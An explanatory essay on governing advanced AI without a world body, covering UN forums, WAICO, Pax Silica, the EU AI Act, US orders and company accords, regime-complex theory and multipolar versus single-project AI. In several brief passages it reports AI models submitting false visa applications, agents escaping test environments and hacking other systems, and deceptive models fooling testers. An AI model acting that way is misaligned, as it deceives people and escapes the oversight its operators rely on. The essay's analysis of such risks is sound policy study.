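# Governing Advanced AI in a Divided World Without a Global Institution

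## What governing AI without a global institution means

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, treaties, technical standards and company policies that shape how people build and use AI systems. Nearly all of it is national, regional or voluntary. Several states and companies, the largest of them in the United States and China, are developing advanced AI. No world body can set rules for all of them or punish those who break them.

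Scholars and officials disagree about how to govern advanced AI without a global institution. Some defend a patchwork of overlapping institutions. Some would rather have many rival AI powers than one that rules the rest. Others favor deterrence between states, a binding agreement between rivals, or coalitions that control access to the technology. Across these positions, people worry that a small group could use AI to seize power, and that competition could push humans out of decisions even if no one seizes power.

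### Basic terms

A *global institution* for AI is a body with near-universal membership and the authority to set and enforce rules on the technology. No such body exists. The United Nations (UN), which has near-universal membership, lacks that authority. The European Union (EU) has a good deal of it, but only over a small part of the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A global institution need not create a singleton, so fear of a world government is not a reason to oppose every such institution. For example, a body that only licensed the largest AI models would leave its member states with their armies, courts and taxes. A singleton could also arise without a global institution, if one state or company gained enough power to command everyone else.

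In a *multipolar world*, several states, companies or AI systems hold great power and none can command the rest. Their power need not be equal. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

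*Unenhanced humans* are people whose intelligence, speed and lifespan have not been raised by implants, genetic change or merger with machines. This describes everyone alive today. The condition matters because people who could speed up their own thinking might keep pace with the systems they oversee. Without that option, people who think at today's speed must direct vast numbers of systems that work much faster.

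Suppose a ministry runs 10,000 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions, and each agent takes one consequential action a minute. If an official needs a minute to judge an action, the ministry needs 10,000 officials on duty at all times to check everything. With 50 on duty, it can check one action in 200. Oversight then depends on how the officials choose their cases, on other AI systems that flag suspicious actions, and on rules that make agents stop and wait. These methods may work well, but they still leave most actions without human review, and the officials have to trust the systems that select what they see.

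Institutions also struggle to keep pace with AI. The UN panel estimated that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The UN's forum on AI governance met in July 2026 and meets next in May 2027. If the trend holds, that capacity will multiply by about 2.7 to 5.7 between the two meetings.

### Control, power and human authority

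"Keeping AI under control" can refer to at least three problems, and an arrangement that solves one may leave the others untouched.

Control, in the narrow sense, means that AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman as saying that a model the American company Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications in 2026. The White House responded by telling AI companies to immediately report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products.

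Another is how people share power over AI among themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered even foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that the restriction forced a global shutdown. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government cited national security, and it may have had good reasons. Even so, one government decided whether people in every other country could use two of the most advanced models, and those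 people had no say.

The remaining problem is that people may stop making decisions even if AI systems behave exactly as intended and citizens share power fairly. A parliament might rely on AI to draft the budget, forecast its effects and summarise the objections, then vote on the result every year. If members could no longer follow the reasoning well enough to propose a different budget, the vote would become a formality. UN Secretary-General António Guterres may have had this in mind when he warned delegates in Geneva against letting the world "vibe-code" humanity's future. Programmers use "vibe-code" to mean accepting AI-written code with little or no reading.

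Measures that help with one of these problems can worsen another. A government that puts all advanced AI under a single agency may make the systems easier to control but also concentrate power in very few hands. Spreading AI among many competitors guards against that concentration, but it may give each competitor a reason to hand decisions to whatever works fastest.

Two governments could sign a text on "human control of AI" and mean quite different things by it. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on a speech that Chinese President Xi Jinping gave in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy may mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She observes that Western safety debates put more weight on threats to human existence from superintelligence. Xi's speech contained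 his first known public mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech took human control to include preserving human judgement and power.

### The UN bodies

One inventory lists more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI governance across borders. Scholars call a set of overlapping institutions with no agreed hierarchy a *regime complex*, and some see the overlap as a strength. A handful of these bodies and a few national measures account for most of what governments could do about advanced AI in December 2026.

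The UN is the closest thing to a global institution for AI, at least in membership. Its General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which states had committed to in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital technology. The first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first international forum on AI to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. Delegates can exchange views and hear evidence there, but they cannot bind a state or a company. Tanner and colleagues record that the General Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York, so the Dialogue may also be short-lived.

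States do not yet agree on what the Dialogue is for. Six months of consultation before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and infrastructure for AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking matters most for now because only they could grant a global institution its powers, and it suggests they care more about sharing the technology than restraining it.

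The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies the Dialogue with evidence. It has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its three-year remit means it could outlast the Dialogue. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations in the first report, arguing that recommendations would politicise the evidence. This protects the panel's standing with governments that want different things, and leaves those governments to decide what to do. The panel also noted that policymakers need evidence in order to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear, which is a problem for everyone in the field.

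### WAICO and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each gathered partners, partly to gain influence. In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries, equal to about 15% of the UN's membership, signed the agreement to establish it.

A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the proposed design with fourteen other AI governance bodies and instruments. The researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, read each founding document and scored its emphasis on several principles. They then computed an index:

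orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Guey and colleagues scored WAICO +2.0, the UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0. They found no established multilateral body that combined WAICO's three features: membership open to any sovereign state, no test of political values for entry, and an agenda built around development. The scores rest on the researchers' own reading and compare a founding announcement with finished laws. The researchers acknowledge that early declarations tend to be less specific than mature law.

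They also rated how complete each arrangement was as an institution. It earned a point if its charter was public, and one more for each of four other features: defined membership, rules for voting, a budget and a secretariat. The EU's AI Act scored five out of five and WAICO scored one. WAICO had a purpose, a host city and, after the July signing, a list of founding members. But at the time of the study, nobody had specified who would pay, who would decide, or how an organisation open to all would make effective rules, and WAICO had no known means of compelling a member to do anything.

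Pax Silica, which the US State Department coordinates, began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. Members make no enforceable promise about how they will develop AI. The State Department can offer them money and smoother trade. In July it invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that verifies and speeds up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

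### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these arrangements that lets a public authority fine developers of general-purpose models under rules written specifically for such models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

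The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could show how far the law reaches. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the strictest AI law in the world would not apply when a new and poorly understood model first runs.

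The Act has other limits. It covers providers that place models on the European market, wherever they have their headquarters, so a company can avoid it by staying out of that market. It does not cover military systems. In 2026 the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months.

### The United States: an order, an accord and older powers

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is narrower in scope than "advanced AI" suggests. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.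 A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may choose those partners together with the government. A model that was dangerous in another area, such as biology, but poor at hacking would presumably not count.

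Every step is optional for the developer. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits, and lawyers at Just Security point out that Trump could not lawfully have required them anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the main weaknesses of a voluntary scheme: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

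Outsiders can hardly check whether any of this has happened. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it and kept the benchmarks and thresholds classified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* takes the same view and calls the framework voluntary in name only.

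The events of June lend that view some support. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic imposed a compulsory export control ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsion. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to entities the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A company that has watched a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight has a strong reason to cooperate voluntarily. But export controls are a blunt tool for making AI safe. The letter governed who could use the models, and it is hard to see how the same power could make a company test a model more carefully before its own American staff use it.

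The accord of 29 September 2026 concerns the companies' internal conduct. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and no Chinese company was involved. The signatories promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) adds that companies were already taking some of these steps or had already promised to.

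The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police one another, while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as voluntary commitments that set out expectations (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, an internet policy research centre, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories acknowledge in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

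The accord did get a timetable. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the force's leaders and the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, an external auditor, and a public plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, which is a modest gain. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, and a company that misses every deadline faces embarrassment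 and whatever pressure the White House chooses to apply.

### The American case against global controls

The Trump administration's case starts from the United States' lead in AI. In the opening of Executive Order 14409, Trump attributes that lead to the industry's talent and a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He treats AI as a contest with China that will have a winner and a loser and no "second place". On these premises, any common limit would hold back the leader more than the others. Trump applied this reasoning to his own government in May, when he declined to sign an earlier draft of the order because he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. He applied it to diplomacy in September, after the United States and China had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. He explained that he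 had wanted to go no further because the United States was ahead.

American officials also make a positive case for their own approach. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland advocated AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. At the Pax Silica summit in June, 34 other nations joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. On this view, countries gain more from American technology and a place in American supply chains than from a world regulator.

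The strength of the case depends on whether the lead is large, lasting and a product of light regulation. The figures on computing power support the claim that it is large. Whether it will last is less clear. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's collection, describes Chinese models as approaching the frontier, and Stratfor's analysts warn that Washington's own restrictions of June could hand Chinese competitors a victory. A lead over China also would not stop an American model from acting against its maker's wishes. The administration accepts some controls, since it imposed an export licence on Anthropic, but it objects to limits that would slow American companies, and even more to limits that other countries would help set.

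### The Chinese case for global governance

Chinese officials start from the position of countries without frontier AI, which is nearly all countries. They speak of a "global intelligence gap" and argue that every sovereign state should have an equal part in closing it. Many existing bodies do not meet that standard. For instance, a group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and it defines itself by its members' shared democratic values, so a state with a different political system has little chance of shaping its rules. Xi added in Shanghai that AI should not undermine the diversity of civilisations. He also called for new laws, systems to monitor risks and plans for emergencies, and maintained China's commitment to open-source AI, which others can download and run for themselves.

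The June shutdown gave every country outside the United States a reason to worry about depending on American models. Many already wanted AI of their own, according to *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026). China may not offer a way out. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees WAICO partly as a way to draw developing countries onto Chinese technology, which would replace one dependence with another. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would honour its principle of diversity where its own politics are at stake. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data and traditional characters to reduce its reliance on Chinese models.

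China's proposals also fall well short of a global institution. WAICO's design makes respect for sovereignty a founding principle, so it could not order a member to halt a dangerous project. This suits Beijing and would suit Washington too, since neither government has offered to let an outside authority overrule it on the AI its companies build.

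## The case for many overlapping institutions

Since neither Washington nor Beijing will accept an outside authority over its AI companies, some scholars ask how much the existing patchwork of institutions could achieve. Several argue that it is at least as good as a single world body, because many overlapping institutions can experiment, adapt and survive failures in ways that one could not.

### Regime complexes

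The term *regime complex* comes from *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), in which Raustiala and Victor examined the rules on who may own and use plants' genetic material. In a 2003 draft, they counted at least six sets of rules that states had written for different purposes and that overlapped in scope, subject and time. In 1983, members of the UN's food agency declared these resources a common heritage that should be freely available. In 1992, under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments recognised each state's sovereign rights over the resources on its territory. Two years later, the founders of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to protect new plant varieties as intellectual property. A company that breeds a new wheat from a wild grass may have to deal with all three sets of rules.

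According to Raustiala and Victor, regime complexes are full of inconsistent rules because negotiators in one forum rarely coordinate closely with those in another. Negotiators often avoid an open clash by choosing wording that can be read in several ways. Governments then find out what the rules mean by applying them, and the results shape the next round of talks. This process can produce some order without anyone deciding which treaty takes precedence, but it takes years.

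The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives three reasons to govern AI through many overlapping institutions. Governments need to make progress on scientific understanding, access and military uses at the same time, and separate bodies can divide the work. Governments can also choose different members for different problems. And they can start with nonbinding commitments when a treaty would take too long or never pass. The paper concedes that nobody coordinates the whole system, which leads to gaps and duplication, and that dissatisfied states can set up rival bodies. It cites cyberspace as a warning of how far discord among major powers can fragment the rules.

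### Ostrom's polycentric governance

Much of the evidence that people can cooperate without a central ruler comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied *polycentric governance*, in which many centres of authority act independently and adjust to one another. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared police forces in American cities and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

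Ostrom's best-known work concerns commons, resources that many people share and could exhaust. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she used the anthropologist Robert Netting's research on Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps. Families there own their fields privately but share forests and summer pastures. The villagers set the rules themselves. In 1483 they signed an agreement forming an association to regulate the common land, and they denied any right in it to outsiders who bought property in the village. A rule from 1517 allowed each citizen to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter.

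Monitoring took the villagers little extra work. Herdsmen looked after all the cows together, and someone had to count each family's animals at the start of the season anyway to determine the family's share of the cheese. A local official could fine anyone who exceeded the limit and keep half of the fine. All citizens voted on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to elect the association's officers.

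Ostrom compared many such cases, including failures, and drew out eight conditions that long-lasting commons tend to meet:

- The resource and the group of users have clear boundaries.
- The rules suit local conditions.
- Most people who live under the rules can help change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
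- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside governments respect the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, small organisations sit within larger ones.

### Centralised or fragmented?

International politics is a closer comparison for AI governance than a village is. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of trade, environmental and other regimes to ask whether states should put AI under one body. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements.

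One argument for a central body is its political power. The WTO's rules carry such weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Where no such authority exists, policies can work against each other for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so their use worked against the climate treaties, and governments did not agree to phase them down until 2016. A single body also saves money for poor states and civil society groups, which cannot afford to send experts to every forum.

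Speed is a reason to prefer fragmented governance, at least when no central body exists yet. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of tariff talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues add that such talks tend to take longer when a few states hold most of the technology and companies know more than governments, which is true of AI. A central body may also be brittle, because lobbyists have a single target and a failure affects everything under its authority. A patchwork of institutions fails completely only if all its parts fail at once.

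States also have to trade wide participation against demanding rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change settled for pledges with few legal obligations, partly so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate. This weakened the agreement for every party, and the United States left anyway. With several smaller agreements on AI, a major power could sign those it can accept and refuse the rest. This is attractive, but it would presumably refuse the agreements that constrain it most.

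Forum shopping, where a state or company takes an issue to whichever body suits it best, could help or harm. Wealthy states resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, pushed it to a specialised agency and then moved it to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and obtained a ban elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful examples, which suggests that a patchwork of institutions gives the most freedom to those who already have the most power.

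They conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than the current patchwork of institutions, but that a badly designed one would be worse, because states would be stuck with it. In the meantime, they propose monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without waiting for instructions.

### What the map of institutions shows

In 2025, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg supplied some of the data for such monitoring by coding more than a hundred institutions in the AI regime complex. An earlier conference paper by Geith, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, set out a method for describing the complex from 2015 to 2024 by its scale, institutional diversity, density and hierarchy. According to Guey and colleagues' summary of the 2025 study, the field has no hierarchy, is concentrated in Europe and has only a weak division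 of labour by function.

The theory predicts the lack of hierarchy. The weak division of labour is more of a problem for supporters, because one of their main arguments is that separate bodies can specialise. The specialisation that does exist may follow political camps. In their own smaller sample, Guey and colleagues found that none of the eight Western and like-minded arrangements made closing the development gap a central goal, while six of the other seven did. The concentration in Europe is also a problem, since most frontier developers are in the United States and China.

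Counting institutions understates how uneven participation is. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none.

### Maas's case for adaptable governance

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote a 2020 comparison of centralised and fragmented governance, developed the argument in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to LawAI's summary, he argues that governance has to adapt to changes in how people use AI, to AI's effects on international law, and to the politics of the regime complex itself, because rules that ignore these changes will be too static.

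Maas therefore prefers rules on what AI systems can do to bans on particular techniques. A hospital and an army may use the same technique, so a ban would affect both. Bans on specific uses have a better record, although negotiators have to define the harm precisely. A ban on AI in the command of nuclear weapons appears to be gaining support. Maas also expects AI to change how governing is done, for example by helping inspectors monitor arms control and environmental agreements.

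He also discusses an old problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, governments can steer it easily but know little about its effects. By the time they know more, changing course is hard. A regime complex partly solves this because a few governments can try provisional rules while others watch, but that works only if the early rules produce evidence before the technology changes substantially.

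### Coordination without a centre

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that governments should expand this distributed system rather than consolidate it. They regard networks as the only form of international cooperation that can keep up with AI. For this to work, more than a hundred bodies would need a way to act consistently.

The simplest way for countries to coordinate their rules is to share standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between rules. If several countries write the same technical standard for testing models into their laws, a developer can prepare one set of tests, and each country keeps the power to enforce its own law. Some supporters of the EU's AI Act expected European rules to become the global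 standard because of the size of the European market. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares this expectation with a more cooperative model, in which the Act is one approach among several and its interaction with the others stays open-ended.

Governments would first have to agree on what they are regulating. The codebook for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has seven labels for the systems that laws cover, including "foundation model", "frontier AI" and "high-impact AI", plus a category for anything else. The researchers recorded each definition separately because two instruments in the same jurisdiction may differ. Shared words do not guarantee agreement either. Guey and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, in which Anna Jobin and her co-authors found wide disagreement about the meaning of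 the same few principles.

Under mutual recognition, governments keep different rules but accept one another's checks. The United States and the EU do this for inspections of medicine factories. American regulators first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, finishing in 2019. A similar agreement for AI might let a British institute's safety tests count in Japan. Each side would have to trust the other's evaluators, which is hard to imagine between the United States and China at present.

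Shared definitions of AI incidents would let governments compare what goes wrong. Nuclear regulators have rated events on a shared seven-level scale since 1990, so an official in one country can quickly grasp how serious an accident in another is. For AI, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published definitions in 2024 and a reporting framework in 2025, but no state has to use them. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it will be of little use if they disagree about what counts as an incident. For example, an American model submitted false visa applications this year, which one government might consider an incident and the other a software fault.

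Finally, one body could act as convener, bringing the others together without commanding them. The conference of parties to the UN climate convention has done this by asking other organisations to reduce emissions in their own fields. The OECD is an obvious candidate for AI. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites Lewin Schmitt's 2021 finding that AI governance centres on it. Cihon and colleagues suggested that either the OECD's AI observatory or a UN coordination board could review how well the regimes fit together. But China is not an OECD member. The UN Dialogue includes all countries, but its members have scheduled only one more session.

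Coordination from below can eventually produce a central institution, as it did when the postwar tariff agreement and many smaller trade treaties came together to form the WTO. That took decades, and governments will need results much sooner if the capacity of AI agents keeps doubling every few months.

### Who decides inside the companies?

Chesterman, a legal scholar who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI governance, reviewed Maas's book and thinks it underrates private power. He notes that Maas writes "we" more than 400 times without explaining why those who hold power would do what "we" need. A few companies decide which frontier models to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Institutions made up of states influence these decisions only indirectly. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to bringing their digital laws into line with human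 rights law by 2030, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

One reply is to give companies a formal place in the institutions. The Carnegie paper predicts that some bodies will include them alongside governments and civil society. This would bring in expertise, but it would also give companies influence over the rules that apply to them. Companies can also choose which forums to join. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group while apparently giving UN forums less priority.

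A better reply is that companies remain subject to states. Chesterman himself stresses that governments still control markets, strategic inputs such as advanced chips, and the firms. In June 2026, a letter from the American government led Anthropic to shut down two of its models worldwide. But governments can change how they use this power. The Biden administration adopted controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce them.

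The reply therefore answers only half of the objection. States can constrain frontier companies, but only a few can do so directly, and those few are the least inclined to accept common rules. For a country without a frontier developer, a large market or a place in the chip supply chain, it matters little in practice whether an American company or the American government makes the decision.

### Commercial and strategic AI

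This approach might cover only part of the problem, even if governments are willing. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across many fields, into two kinds. "Low-AGI" covers commercial systems for the public, and "High-AGI" covers systems that states build for defence, intelligence and their own survival. Max accepts that a regime complex can govern Low-AGI, where regulators meet engineers, outsiders audit products and researchers publish their tests.

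Max argues that strategic AI is different because rival military programmes pursue incompatible goals, rather than working as several institutions on a shared problem. The states involved lack common norms, openness about their capabilities and a way to verify promises. He adds that people think about distant things in abstract terms, so officials who never deal with the other side's engineers infer its intentions from ideology and have no experience to correct them. He concludes that better institutional design would not solve this.

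Max nevertheless expects commercial cooperation to continue alongside strategic rivalry. His model is the EU's relationship with Russia, in which trade and energy links survived years of political crisis. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45% to under 20% within three years. A security conflict can evidently spread to commerce, which makes the outlook for overlapping institutions worse than Max suggests.

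The two kinds of AI are also hard to separate when one model can serve both purposes. Chesterman describes a dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, whose chief executive asked that its general-purpose Claude model not be used for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. If armies use commercial models, rules on commercial AI may cover some strategic uses, but governments will also have a stronger motive to resist those rules.

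Autonomous weapons offer some evidence that states can discuss strategic AI in a shared institution. The Science Diplomat's "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (November 2026) reports that governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November, after 13 years of talks, to start developing international rules. They left open whether the rules would be binding. The United States proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Russia resisted binding rules. The slow pace and the evasions largely support Max's view, however.

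Chatham House, a London research institute, goes further, arguing that the race between the United States and China is preventing forums on shared risks from emerging. This slightly overstates the situation in late 2026, given the UN Dialogue and the incident channel, although neither restrains a military programme. Supporters of overlapping institutions can reasonably concede the point and limit their claim to commercial AI. Max similarly recommends that international bodies concentrate on technical standards and on tracking when a system moves from commercial to classified use. Strategic programmes would then need another remedy, such as deterrence or an agreement between the rivals.

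### Do Ostrom's conditions hold for frontier models?

Everyone shares the risk from frontier AI, but the technology itself is not a commons in the way a pasture is, since a company can easily exclude people from its model. Climate change is also a shared risk, and Ostrom applied polycentric governance to it, while acknowledging that some actors would free-ride or move their activity to places without rules.

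Elinor Ostrom's condition of clear boundaries is fairly easy to meet for AI, because few organisations can train a frontier model and most of the necessary computing power is in two countries. The boundary disappears, though, once a developer lets anyone download a model. Her condition that people affected by the rules help make them is much harder to meet. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the families who would suffer from overgrazing voted on the rules, but most people who would suffer from a serious AI failure have no vote in any country with a frontier developer.

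Monitoring is harder still. Anyone could count cows, and every family had a reason to want an honest count. Rival AI companies have a similar reason to watch one another, but the important events happen inside private data centres, and the US government's tests of covered models are classified. The external auditors that American companies have promised to appoint by 31 December could help if they get real access and report to someone other than the companies, but they will have no equivalent role in China.

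Penalties that start small suit offences that do little damage. One extra cow did not ruin the pasture, so the village could fine the owner and expect better behaviour the next summer. Many AI harms are similarly limited, such as those from a biased hiring tool or a badly labelled product, and regulators can learn from them. The approach fails if the first serious offence is catastrophic, such as a model helping someone cause a pandemic, because a fine of 3% of turnover would then do little good.

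Local self-government was also often backed by law. In the California groundwater basins that Ostrom studied for her doctorate, water users negotiated limits on pumping and relied on courts to make them binding. An American and a Chinese developer could negotiate limits on their models too, but no court has authority over both.

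## The case for many rival AI powers over a single one

No court has authority over both American and Chinese developers, and some writers see this as a protection. They argue that the world is safer when many rivals hold advanced AI than when a single project does, whatever institutions exist. That project could belong to a company or to a government that has taken over its country's AI laboratories.

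*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on emerging technologies, makes a fairly modest case for many AI powers, claiming only that people have neglected such scenarios. It concedes four dangers in them: dangerous biological and cyber capabilities could spread, someone might always be attempting a takeover, rivals pursuing their own interests could leave everyone worse off, and the United States could lose its chance to secure liberal values worldwide. The essay counters with seven dangers of a single project, but most get only a sentence or two, and several are closer to assertions than arguments.

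### Errors, first strikes and history

The best-supported claim is that rivals expose one another's errors and deceptions. According to the essay, a single organisation typically spends less on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) than a whole field of competitors does. It gives no figures, but notes that after many model releases the public found faults that the company's own testers had missed. This is a real argument, but it supports wide access to models more than it supports having many developers, since a monopolist could also let the public test its model.

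Under a monopoly, there would be no independently built AI to compare with the monopolist's own. A reader commenting on the essay points out that AIs of unrelated design are less likely to collude in deceiving people, so people could have one criticise another's answers. Suppose a deceptive model has an even chance of fooling any one team of testers. Five teams with independent methods would catch it about 97% of the time, but only half the time if they all used the same tests. The teams would need access to the model, which rival companies rarely give one another before release.

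The essay's claim about first strikes has a plausible mechanism, but the essay gives no evidence for it, cites no historical case and doesn't estimate the likelihood. Several states already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and one of them might attack if it believed a rival's AI project was about to give its owner command over everyone else, whether or not it was right. The same fear could arise among many powers whenever one pulled ahead, and some strategists hope to use it as a deterrent.

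The essay mostly asserts its historical claim. It links concentrated rule to totalitarianism, human rights abuses and genocide, and describes divided institutions as more resilient, but it names no regimes and makes no comparison. Dictatorships within countries lend the claim some support. But nobody has ever ruled the whole world, and a fair comparison would also have to count deaths in wars between rival powers.

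The remaining dangers are internal to the project. An organisation with ultimate power would attract ruthless people who want to run it, give attackers a single target, and let its leaders impose their values on everyone permanently. It might also stagnate. Only this last danger is illustrated with an example, the boards that review research on human subjects, whose mission has expanded over time.

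### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gives a fuller account of when dispersed power is safe. He first set it out in "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. In the sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he defends what he calls decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up technology but favour inventions that protect over those that harm, and inventions that spread power over those that concentrate it.

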